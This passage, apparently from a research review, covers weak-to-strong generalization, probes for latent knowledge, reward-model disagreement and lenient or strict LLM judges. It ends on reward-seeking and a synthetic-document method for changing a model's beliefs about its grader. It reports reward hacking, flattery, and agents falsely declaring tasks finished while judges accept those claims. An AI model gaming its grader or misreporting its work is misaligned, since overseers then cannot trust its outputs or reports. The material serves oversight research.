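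In the most extreme test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, which means the students learned almost nothing except to repeat the verdict. With the confidence method, it fell from around 80% to about 5%.

Burns and colleagues warn that this may resemble the future more closely than their main experiments do. The students in those experiments had learned from human text and had no particular practice at predicting the errors of small models. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so it may copy a human supervisor more easily. The main results may therefore be too optimistic about students of human labelers. They also worry that the students had already read human-level answers to similar questions,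 which made correct answers unusually easy to draw out. The image experiment partly eases this second worry, because its student had learned from pictures without labels and still beat AlexNet.

### What decides whether a student inherits an error

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes two ways a student can surpass its supervisor, which may explain these results. In pseudo-label correction, the student gives the right answer where the supervisor's label was wrong. In coverage expansion, it generalizes to cases that the supervisor's labels did not cover. An overseer for answers that nobody can check would need coverage expansion, but the accuracy tests above mostly measure pseudo-label correction.

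*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower limits on a student's error. The student is limited mainly by the quality of its supervisor and by the training objective, and too much training makes it fit the supervisor's errors. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper also proves that under certain assumptions a student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree.

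It may seem odd that disagreement guarantees improvement. The reason is easiest to see with squared errors and a student that can express only certain patterns. Such a student learns the part of the supervisor's error that fits those patterns and filters out the rest:

- supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part
- student's error = inherited part + whatever the student gets wrong even with correct labels

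If the student would make no errors when trained on correct labels, it improves on the supervisor by exactly the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out, and its answers differ from the supervisor's by the same amount.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) uses this split to choose between supervisors. In one example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures arise if the supervisor's error has two parts, of size 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. If the student inherits only the small part, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it inherits only the large part, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

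The most accurate labeler may not be the best teacher. A physician who gets 10% of answers wrong because she always misreads one kind of study could produce a worse student than a colleague who gets 20% wrong at random. Li and Cai prove that choosing or weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than choosing them by the errors the student will learn from them.

This explanation is not reassuring for large models. The students improve because they cannot reproduce their supervisors' mistakes, whereas a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can reproduce many human mistakes. Such a model might still learn the truth first, or favor it because it is simpler, but it would lack this protection.

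Li and Cai also show why a developer can't calculate from unlabeled examples alone what a student will inherit. In one of their constructions, each case has three features, u, z and v, each randomly +1 or −1. The supervisor gives the answer 2u + z + v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. The correct answer is either ½u + v or its negative.

| | If the correct answer is ½u + v | If the correct answer is −½u − v |
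|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's average squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's average squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Effect of learning from the supervisor | Worse by 1 | Better by 3 |

A developer with unlimited cases but no correct labels sees the same thing in both columns. The student's disagreement with its supervisor is the same in each, but the student has become worse in one and better in the other. The guarantee about disagreement doesn't apply here because the student can't get either answer entirely right. Li and Cai prove that any method without correct labels must be wrong at least half the time, in at least one of the two situations, about whether the student has become better or worse.

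Correct labels resolve the ambiguity, and a developer may not need many. To choose weights for ten supervisors, for instance, the developer must estimate at most nine unknowns, however large the student is. But the correct labels have to come from the same kind of cases the student will face, so this doesn't help with medical answers that no labeler can check. The proofs also cover only students whose output changes linearly with the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network.

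### Training only on labels that look reliable

Another approach is to discard the supervisor's mistakes before the student sees them. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict whether a supervisor's answer was correct from the supervisor's internal activations at the end of the answer. They trained this network, called a trust function, on questions with known answers, used it to select the labels that looked most reliable on a different set of questions, and trained the student on those labels.

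In one test, a model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 13 billion on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday social situations.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 73.8% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen labels | 74.7% |
| Student trained on trusted labels | 80.9% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, so the random labels recovered 12% of the possible gain and the trusted labels 96%. Burns and colleagues' formula starts from the supervisor's accuracy instead. On that measure, the random labels would have recovered 83%, but the student would already have had a PGR of 81% before training. A high PGR can therefore mainly reflect what the student already knew.

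Across eight pairings of supervisor and student on these questions, students trained on trusted labels performed statistically the same as students trained on correct labels in five cases, better in one and worse in two. The method also worked on competition mathematics, where a supervisor that answered only about 4% of the test problems correctly helped raise a student from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% for correct labels. About 31% of the trusted labels in that experiment were wrong, so the student must have learned little from the wrong ones, perhaps because wrong answers to hard problems seldom follow a pattern.

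These students appear to have learned the truth about as well as they could have from correct labels. Extrapolation is still needed, because the trust function has to recognize correct answers outside its own training data. It did so when the new questions had the same format, such as from one set of multiple-choice questions to another, but it did worse when the format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Filtering also tends to keep easy examples, so a student may receive few labels on hard ones.

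The trust function is itself a judge. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that 2% of the labels it selected on the multiple-choice questions were wrong, a measure similar to its false-acceptance rate. A developer can make it stricter by keeping fewer labels, but it will then reject more good ones. For the students, they report only overall accuracy, which does not show whether the remaining errors are mostly false acceptances or false rejections.

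### Alice, Bob and two readings of the same labels

In the experiments so far, the supervisor's mistakes were in the training data, so a rule that copied them fit the data better. ARC's puzzle is harder to test because the labels are all correct and two rules fit them equally well. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created that situation in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*.

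Researchers trained language models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a mistaken rule when "Bob" did. In an addition task, for example, when the prompt named Bob, the models accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions, and ranked the questions by difficulty.

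They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The training examples were easy questions with Alice's name, each labeled with the correct answer. A probe could fit those labels by reading the model's representation of the truth or of the answer it is about to give. These two kinds of probe give different results under Bob's name. The test used hard questions with Bob's name, so both the difficulty and the name differed from the training examples.

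Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how often it rated a random true statement above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. The best type of probe averaged 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's mistaken answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained with correct labels under Alice's name scored 0.87 on hard questions. The best type of probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores, although nothing in its training data favored the truth over the model's output.

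Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say, and both fit the training labels. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe performed nearly as well on its training distribution as a probe on the best layer. Choosing the layer this way can influence which rule a probe learns, and it requires no labels on hard questions.

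The experiments also included two methods that look for a pattern in the activations and use labels only to decide which end of the pattern means "true". These methods rarely tracked the model's output, which suggests they have a useful inductive bias, but they recovered only 54% of the difference. Giving them all the questions instead of just the easy ones reduced that to 15% for one method and 36% for the other.

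The experiment shows that correct labels on easy questions can produce a truthful probe. But Alice was always right, so the experiment cannot distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks what Alice would say. ARC's human simulator corresponds to an Alice who makes mistakes on the hardest questions, whom these experiments did not include. The models had also received correct answers to the same kinds of question during training, so a representation of the truth was useful to them.

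The scoring method measures only whether true statements rank above false ones, so it does not show whether the probes tended to accept false statements or reject true ones. A probe could rank every statement perfectly and still approve nearly all of them if the developer set the cutoff too low. A cutoff chosen on easy questions might also be wrong for hard ones. Mallen and colleagues did not report false acceptance or false rejection rates at any cutoff.

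### Instruction-following or familiar-looking text

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which are closer to practical overseers than probes are. Their models read an instruction and two responses and chose the response that followed the instruction better. The researchers built 69 tests with training examples from one kind of task and test examples from another.

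Many results looked strong. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge Python programs was 84% accurate at judging answers about US history. After training on easy visual puzzles, it was 75% accurate on much harder ones. These scores suggest, but do not establish, that the model had learned what following an instruction means.

The same model did much worse on other tests, which were designed to separate instruction-following from things that usually accompany it. The table shows some of the results, where guessing would score 50%. The last column shows what the model could achieve with training closer to the test.

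| Training examples | Test | Accuracy | With closer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Reasoning problems where people tend to give a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 100% |
| Python programs | Instructions that ask for a wrong answer | 42% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying them | 46% | 92% |
| Python programs | Questions about common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
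| Visual puzzles | Resisting the urge to echo a user's mistake | 94% | 97% |

The model had therefore not learned to judge whether a response followed the instruction. It had not simply learned to prefer true answers either, since it favored the tempting wrong answer on most of the reasoning problems. Clymer and colleagues found that its choices depended more closely on which response looked like ordinary internet text. They compared the model with an untrained policy that chose whichever response the underlying language model predicted better. Across all the tests, the trained model's choices matched this policy's on 70% of examples and the correct answer on 66%.

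They checked whether the model had learned this as a shortcut that worked on the training examples. If it had, the resemblance should have been strongest where familiar-looking text was most often the right choice in training, but the relationship was weak. They suggest instead, on evidence they describe as weak, that later training more easily picks up features that were common in the model's original training text. If they are right, the bias comes from what the model already represents, which also determines description length for a pretrained model.

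Larger models did better on the tests that changed only the subject or format, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to separate the possible rules. This illustrates how a model can handle ordinary changes of subject well and still have learned the wrong rule. The models all had between 3 and 30 billion parameters and date from 2023, so the result may not hold for today's much larger ones.

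A few examples from the test task often fixed the problem. On most of the tests where this was tried, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the test task completely changed how the model generalized. A bias toward short responses was harder to remove. When the better response was always the shorter one in the original training data and the longer one in the test, the model still preferred short responses even after a tenth of its training examples contradicted this. By the end of training it fit all its examples, so it may have memorized the contradicting ones while still preferring short responses elsewhere.

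Clymer and colleagues also tested seven training methods on the 15 hardest cases. The best one averaged the model's internal activations separately for good and bad responses, then used the difference between the two averages to judge new responses. It did better overall than ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy was near or below chance in 6 of the 15 cases.

As with the ChatGPT preference data, the models always chose between two responses, so these experiments did not measure rates of false acceptance or false rejection. A reward model that prefers familiar text might accept fluent mistakes and reject correct answers that are written strangely. Measuring this would require having the model accept or reject each response separately.

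### Why beating a supervisor is not extrapolating to a better one

ARC's proposal needs a model to continue a trend across several overseers. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments learned from one supervisor at a time, so they had no trend to continue. Any student that surpassed its supervisor did so because it had already learned more or because the supervisor's errors were hard to copy.

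A high PGR also can't show how far a student would surpass its supervisor. In the SmartVault example, where H(n) detects thefts of difficulty up to n, suppose H(10) supervises a student and the researchers can verify thefts of difficulty up to 30. A student that has learned H(37) and one that has learned the truth would both have a PGR of 100%.

Some of the experiments used chains of models. For chess, Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. This worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly, though it helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on the preference task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built similar chains with their trust functions and report that the gains accumulated. In both cases, each model labeled the data for the next one, and neither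 group asked a model to predict the verdicts of a supervisor further along the chain than any it had seen.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to testing what happens beyond the range of the labels, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles well above their training difficulty, up to a rating of about 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. This looks a little like learning H(M), which improves on every labeler and then stops improving. But the hardest puzzles may have been beyond the models' ability, and finding a good move is a different task from judging one.

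A proper test could use chess. A developer could train a model on verdicts about moves from players rated 1000, 1300 and 1500, with each player's rating attached, and then ask it for the verdicts of a player rated 2500. The developer could then use a chess engine to count how many bad moves the model approved and how many good ones it rejected. None of the experiments described here did this. For judges of ordinary text, the closest evidence comes from evaluators trained on the same labels and then tested on unfamiliar answers.

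## How trained evaluators disagree on new answers, and which way they err

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The reward model reads a question x and an answer y and outputs a number r(x, y). Under the standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

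P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

Two answers with equal rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Because only differences between rewards count, adding five points to the reward of every answer to one question leaves the fit unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) removes this ambiguity by pushing the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero. This makes rewards from different models comparable, but the zero point is only a convention. Two dangerous medical answers might get rewards of 1 and −1, and so might two excellent answers to another question. A developer who accepts everything above zero would then accept a dangerous answer and reject an excellent one. Comparisons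 therefore don't determine whether a reward model is strict or lenient, even on familiar questions, because that depends on the cutoff the developer chooses.

### Twenty-five reward models from one set of labels

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models differ when they learn from the same labels. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, the five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between replies from an assistant. The third used labels on whether one text supports another, to train models to judge whether a summary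 is faithful to its source.

On held-out examples from the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

The researchers then had a language model write several summaries of the same post, and each reward model scored each one. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models gave the same summary the highest score.

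| Candidates | Same pretraining | Different pretraining | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the best few of 64 summaries may be almost equally good, so the scores are more informative. With 64 candidates, a reward model gave its top-ranked summaries an average reward of 2.88. Models that shared its pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The gap did not disappear in larger models.

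So the pretraining seed, set before the model was trained on any human preferences, influenced how the model extended those preferences to new answers. This fits the earlier point that a rule's description length depends on what a model already represents. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a language model to earn more reward, made the reward models' rankings diverge further, especially when the researchers let the language model move far from its starting point.

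*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar spread among ten reward models trained on the same preferences from one shared base model. Across four groups of test questions, the variance in the reward for a given answer averaged more than 4, or a typical deviation of about two points. The models differed by more than a constant offset. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a two-point shift is enough to turn a 50% preference into an 88% preference.

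### Why averaging reward models only partly helps

Averaging several reward models can help when they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used single reward models and ensembles of five to choose the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one from the same language model 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and 90.0% for an ensemble with different pretraining. The larger model was trained on the same preferences as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors, but a separate language model that was not trained on those preferences also favored the ensembles.

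However, reinforcement learning exploited errors that the ensemble members shared. Assistants trained against the reward models began to answer in lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After training, about half were lists for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble. Summaries also doubled in length, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. On the third task, training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers, so they contained less that could be wrong.

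Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. ARC identified the same weakness in the proposal to train many reporters and look for disagreement.

Later reviews reach the same conclusion. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds that averaging the models' parameters, another common remedy, also leaves blind spots that a language model can exploit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an experiment by Gleave and Irving (2022) in which requesting new labels where an ensemble was uncertain worked no better than requesting them at random, probably because the ensemble's members shared a pretrained model and were too similar.

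Language models prompted to grade answers also agree for reasons other than quality. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) collected 105,600 evaluations of 32 models by three leading judges. The judges' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. Sharing only the structure of a scoring guide restored 62% of the total agreement. The judges were least consistent about the best answers, which suggests that extrapolating to even better answers would be unreliable.

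A developer can reduce disagreement by building in a stronger assumption. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so every comparison involving an answer helps to estimate that score. A more general preference model can learn each pair separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) derives upper bounds on the errors of both approaches when a single score does exist. With K possible answers and the same labeling budget, the bound for the general model is about √K times as large, or ten times as large for 100 answers. These are bounds, not measured errors, and the reward model's advantage disappears if people's preferences don't fit a single score, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

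### A test for lenient extrapolation

This disagreement does not show that evaluators tend to be lenient. To show that an evaluator has extrapolated leniently, a researcher must find that it accepts more bad answers than its labelers do, on cases where the correct verdict is known.

Suppose the labelers approve 20 of 100 flawed answers. An evaluator that also approves 20 may have copied their leniency, and one that approves 10 is stricter than they are. One that approves 35 meets the condition, but the researcher should also check how it judges good answers. If it rejects many more of those than the labelers do, it may be worse at judging both good and flawed answers.

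The correct verdicts have to come from a source other than the labelers. Many studies treat human verdicts as correct, which sets the humans' false acceptance rate to zero. Any evaluator that accepts an answer the humans rejected then appears lenient, even if it is right. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test for whether a model can replace human annotators. In its simulations, a better model agreed less with the humans when only the humans were biased, and the share of better models that passed the test fell from 100% to about 90%.

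A prompted judge's labelers include everyone who wrote the training text as well as the people who rated the model's answers, and nobody knows how many bad answers they would accept. The best available substitute for them is often a group of competent people doing the same task.

### Judges that accept too much

The largest set of measurements described here comes from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). *OSReward* tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing. The models were given records of 1,019 runs, of which 440 had succeeded and 579 had failed. They saw the agent's written reasoning and actions, plus the last five screenshots. Three people also judged each run independently after reading the full record, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements.

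Of the 27 judges, 23 had a higher rate of false acceptance than of false rejection. The table shows five of them. The last column covers a subset of 284 difficult runs, and human annotators had disagreed on most of these.

| Judge | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted | Difficult failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.9% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.2% | 12.2% | 32.3% |
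| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 7.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.2% | 53.7% | 98.5% |

The judges' most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, typically one that the agent had declared finished. They relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing its written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5–7%. A majority vote among the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the three tended to make mistakes on the same runs.

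Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a larger imbalance in an educational task. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

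The overall approval rate hides this failure, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones. It approves

0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 75% ≈ 94.4%

of all the feedback, which is close to the true 92.5%. A developer who only wants to know how often a model gives valid feedback would barely notice the problem. One who uses the judge to remove bad feedback would keep three-quarters of it.

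Jain and colleagues also tried combining the judges. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They estimated each model's share of valid feedback more accurately by using human-checked examples to measure and correct for the judges' error rates. This reduced the largest error to 1.2 percentage points, but it doesn't identify which items are invalid.

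### Judges that reject too much

Four of Sun and colleagues' judges were too strict instead, including GPT-5.2, which rejected more than a quarter of successful runs. A judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to questions about statutes, also erred mainly by being too strict. Two human raters graded answers using the official answers and relevant legal documents. The judge rejected 15% of the answers they marked correct and accepted about 3% of those they marked incorrect. It tended to reject accurate answers that lacked detail.

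Models that judge essays can also be stricter than humans. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Kundu and Barbosa (2024), who found that language models gave essays lower scores than humans did, and Mathew and colleagues (2026), who found that models penalized minor errors that humans discounted.

The direction of error can change within a single task. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that two judges jointly accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that humans had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Individual judges also rejected 25–29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. The judges were lenient towards some wrong answers from strong models and strict towards unexpected right ones. A single figure for leniency would hide this, and the faithful overseer has neither tendency.

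The wording of a judge's prompt can matter too. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 accepted 43% of the items that a majority of human annotators had rejected. Adding one sentence that encouraged conservative judgments raised its agreement with the annotators from 0.40 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since one sentence improved agreement, some of the model's leniency probably comes from setting too low a bar for acceptance rather than from an inability to recognize bad work.

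### How the judges compare with people

These studies show that model judges are often lenient, but not that they are more lenient than the people they learned from. People can be lenient too. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two researchers scored whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing, and the correct answers were known. Their average score was high for all 50 matching pairs, but low for only 82.7% of the 52 non-matching pairs. All their errors were on the lenient side, so a judge that accepted about 17% of the non-matching pairs would be no more lenient than they were.

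For the computer-using agents, two annotators agreed on 83.3% of the runs before review. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 91% of the time, close to the best model judge's 89.7%. If they shared mistakes, their true accuracy would be lower. The agreement rate doesn't show which way the annotators erred, so it can't show whether a model accepted more failures than one unaided person would have.

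Sun and colleagues' own reward models allow a closer comparison, because other models supplied their labels. They collected about 100,000 verdicts on which several strong judges were almost unanimous, then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to reproduce them. A second round of training targeted failed runs that looked successful. The table compares the trained model with the benchmark's three most accurate judges, which are assumed here to resemble those that supplied the labels.

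| | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs accepted | Difficult successful runs rejected | Difficult failed runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three most accurate judges | 7–9% | 11–12% | 28–34% | 30–35% |
| Small model before training | 1.1% | 40.1% | 2.3% | 85.9% |
| Small model after training | 13.4% | 14.0% | 33.7% | 42.4% |

Across all the runs, the trained model had higher rates of both false acceptance and false rejection than the three judges, so it was less accurate but not especially lenient. On the difficult runs, its false acceptance rate was 8 to 12 points higher than theirs, while its false rejection rate was at most 6 points higher. This looks like mild lenient extrapolation, but the small model accepted nearly everything before training, so the extra false acceptances may be left over from that tendency rather than the result of a rule it inferred from the labels. A similar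 experiment that started from a strict model could test this.

### Judges' own answers and agreeable answers

*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024) and Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) on language-model judges that overrate their own answers or those of related models. *CARE* (2026) warns that such biases can compound when a developer combines many judges.

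A judge may rate its own answers higher because they are better. To test whether it is also more lenient toward them than people are, a researcher would need to collect wrong answers from the judge and equally wrong answers from another model, then have both the judge and people evaluate them. If people accept 20% of each group but the judge accepts 30% of its own wrong answers and 20% of the others, the judge has a leniency that those people don't. One possible cause is the preference for familiar-looking text that Clymer and colleagues found in reward models, because a model's own style is familiar to it. The studies mentioned here establish favoritism, but they don't make this comparison with labelers.

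Reward models can also favor answers that agree with the user. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites experiments in which reward models rewarded flattery or length regardless of quality. This is lenient extrapolation only if the effect is stronger in the reward model than in its labelers, and comparing how often each leads to a wrong choice can be misleading. Suppose labelers prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a blunt correct one 60% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference perfectly will give the agreeable answer a slightly higher reward. A developer who always keeps the higher-rated answer will then choose the wrong one every time, even though the reward model's preference is no stronger than the labelers'.

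The rise from 60% to 100% is the majority-vote effect from the chess experiment and can occur without any error in extrapolation. A fair test would compare the reward model's predicted probability with 60%, or its choices with those of a majority of labelers.

### Simulated students and customers

Developers also use language models to play the people an assistant will serve. In a typical setup, a simulated student talks to a tutoring model, which earns reward if the student appears to have learned. Jessy Lin and Nicholas Tomlin argue in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* (2025) that these simulated users are too easily satisfied. When they asked a model to act as a beginner in linear algebra, it immediately understood any explanation, corrected a subtle mistake by the teacher, and proved a graduate-level theorem. A simulated customer looking for an espresso machine accepted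 any reasonable machine once the assistant said that reviews recommended it.

Training a tutor against that student would give it no incentive to explain well, and training a shopping assistant against that customer would give it no incentive to ask what the customer cares about. Lin and Tomlin attribute part of the problem to training that makes models helpful assistants. For example, a simulated patient volunteers every symptom, while real patients often forget or conceal some.

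In their second post, *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, they also blame missing information. Two people who claim to know a mathematical technique may understand it very differently, and a transcript seldom records the difference. A model trained on such transcripts may behave like the average person who makes the claim, so it would not simulate a student with a hidden misconception. Lin and Tomlin suggest collecting more data about each person, such as students' spoken reasoning as they solve problems.

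Their posts give examples and arguments but no error rates. A researcher could measure the leniency by giving the same explanations to real students and to simulations of them, then testing the students. The simulations would be lenient if they reported understanding more often than the students did in cases where the students then failed the test. A simulation may well have understood the explanation itself, but its task was to predict whether the student would.

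### Searching for answers that pass

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 candidate answers, of which 995 are bad. An evaluator that accepts 1% of bad answers will accept about ten of them. If it also accepts all five good answers, two-thirds of the accepted answers are bad. A human labeler with the same error rate would produce the same result, so this can happen even if the evaluator hasn't learned to be lenient.

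Choosing the highest-scoring answer also favors answers that the evaluator overrates, even if it doesn't overrate answers in general. Suppose the true quality of answers has a standard deviation of one point, and the evaluator's errors have the same spread, average zero and are unrelated to quality. The top-rated of 1,000 answers will have a rating about 4.6 points above average, and half of that excess, about 2.3 points, will be error.

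The same effect appears in Eisenstein and colleagues' data. When one summary was chosen at random, a reward model and others with different pretraining both gave an average reward of 0.67. When the best of 64 was chosen instead, the first model's average was 2.88 and the others' was 2.35. Selection produced this gap, since there was none with a random summary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore stresses that a reward model must be reliable both on the existing labels and on the answers that optimization will select.

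To separate the effect of selection from a learned bias, a researcher can measure false acceptances by both the evaluator and its labelers, first on answers generated before any search and then on answers the search selects. A difference between evaluator and labelers on the first set comes from what the evaluator learned or from its cutoff, while a difference on the second set also reflects selection.

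An evaluator that has learned to be lenient makes more errors for the search to find. Sun and colleagues calculate that even a modest round of reinforcement learning would require 51,200 verdicts. If 57% of the runs being judged failed, as in their benchmark, a judge with Claude Opus 4.8's error rate would reward about 3,200 failures, and one with GPT-4o's would reward about 9,000.

Strictness also does harm, but it can do less than leniency when good answers are rare and the developer needs only a few. If the judges' measured error rates held on 1,000 runs of which 50 succeeded, GPT-5.2 would accept about 37 successes and 74 failures, while Qwen3-VL-30B would accept all 50 successes and 510 failures. GPT-5.2 would leave the developer far fewer failures to sort through, but if it tends to reject unusual solutions, the 13 successes it discards may include the ones the developer most wanted.

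## What reward training did to o3's reliance on its grader

Unlike picking the top-rated answer, reinforcement learning changes the model. It can teach the model reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what its grader rewards even where the developer or user wants something else. A model gets no reward just for imagining a lenient grader, even though such a grader would be easier to satisfy. Whether reward favors leniency depends on who sets the reward and whether anyone scores the case at all.

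### When reward favors leniency

Suppose a model writes medical answers and earns 1 point for each one approved. If it answers quickly, it misreads a study 30% of the time. It can instead check its reading first, but then it loses 0.1 points to a length penalty. A physician grades half the answers and rejects any that misread a study. A labeler who spends a minute on each answer grades the other half and never notices the misreadings. The prompt contains a clue about who is grading.

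| Grader the model assumes | Points from the one-minute labeler | Points from the physician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the one-minute labeler | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Always the physician | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Whoever is really grading | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

A model that overestimates how lenient its grader is loses points with the physician, and one that overestimates how strict its grader is wastes effort on the other labeler. So when a grader scores the outputs, reward favors an accurate picture of that grader, whether the grader is lenient or strict.

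An accurate picture of the grader includes her blind spots. If the physician approves any well-written analysis of raw trial data because she can't fault it, a model earns 0.9 points if it checks the data and 1 point if it doesn't. If she rejects whatever she can't verify, a model earns more by avoiding such analyses, even sound ones.

If the developer never sends analyses of trial data to a grader, one model might write them to satisfy the physician, another might write them to satisfy a faithful overseer, and a third might stop checking because nobody will score the result. All three get the same total reward. Reward can affect unscored answers only through what the model learned from scored ones. The same is true when a model is asked what a judge better than any labeler would decide, if nobody can score its reply.

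Reward directly favors leniency when a model's own verdicts set its reward. Suppose the model judges its own answers, earns a point for each one it approves, and training adjusts how it judges. If 60 of 100 answers are good, accurate judging earns 60 points and approving everything earns 100. The developer could check a share q of the approvals and deduct c points for each wrong one. Approving a bad answer would then earn 1 − qc points on average, so if the developer checks 5% of approvals, the deduction must exceed 20 points for rejecting a bad answer to score higher than approving it. For analyses that nobody can check, q is zero and no deduction is large enough.

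A developer can avoid this by using a fixed copy of the model as the judge. The copy's verdicts then can't drift, though the model that writes the answers can still learn which flaws the copy misses.

These calculations show which beliefs about a grader would get a model the most reward, but they don't show that training produces such beliefs, because a model can also get reward through habits that don't involve thinking about a grader. It is hard to tell which has happened, since a model whose goal is to help the user and one whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping the user.

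### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its behavior changed. Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, works as follows:

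1. Choose two options that exclude each other and make no difference to whether a program works. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension.
2. Describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's automated code grader prefers comprehensions, and have a language model expand the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. Do the same for a second party, such as users, who prefer loops.
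3. Finetune one copy of the model on both sets of documents. Finetune another copy on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

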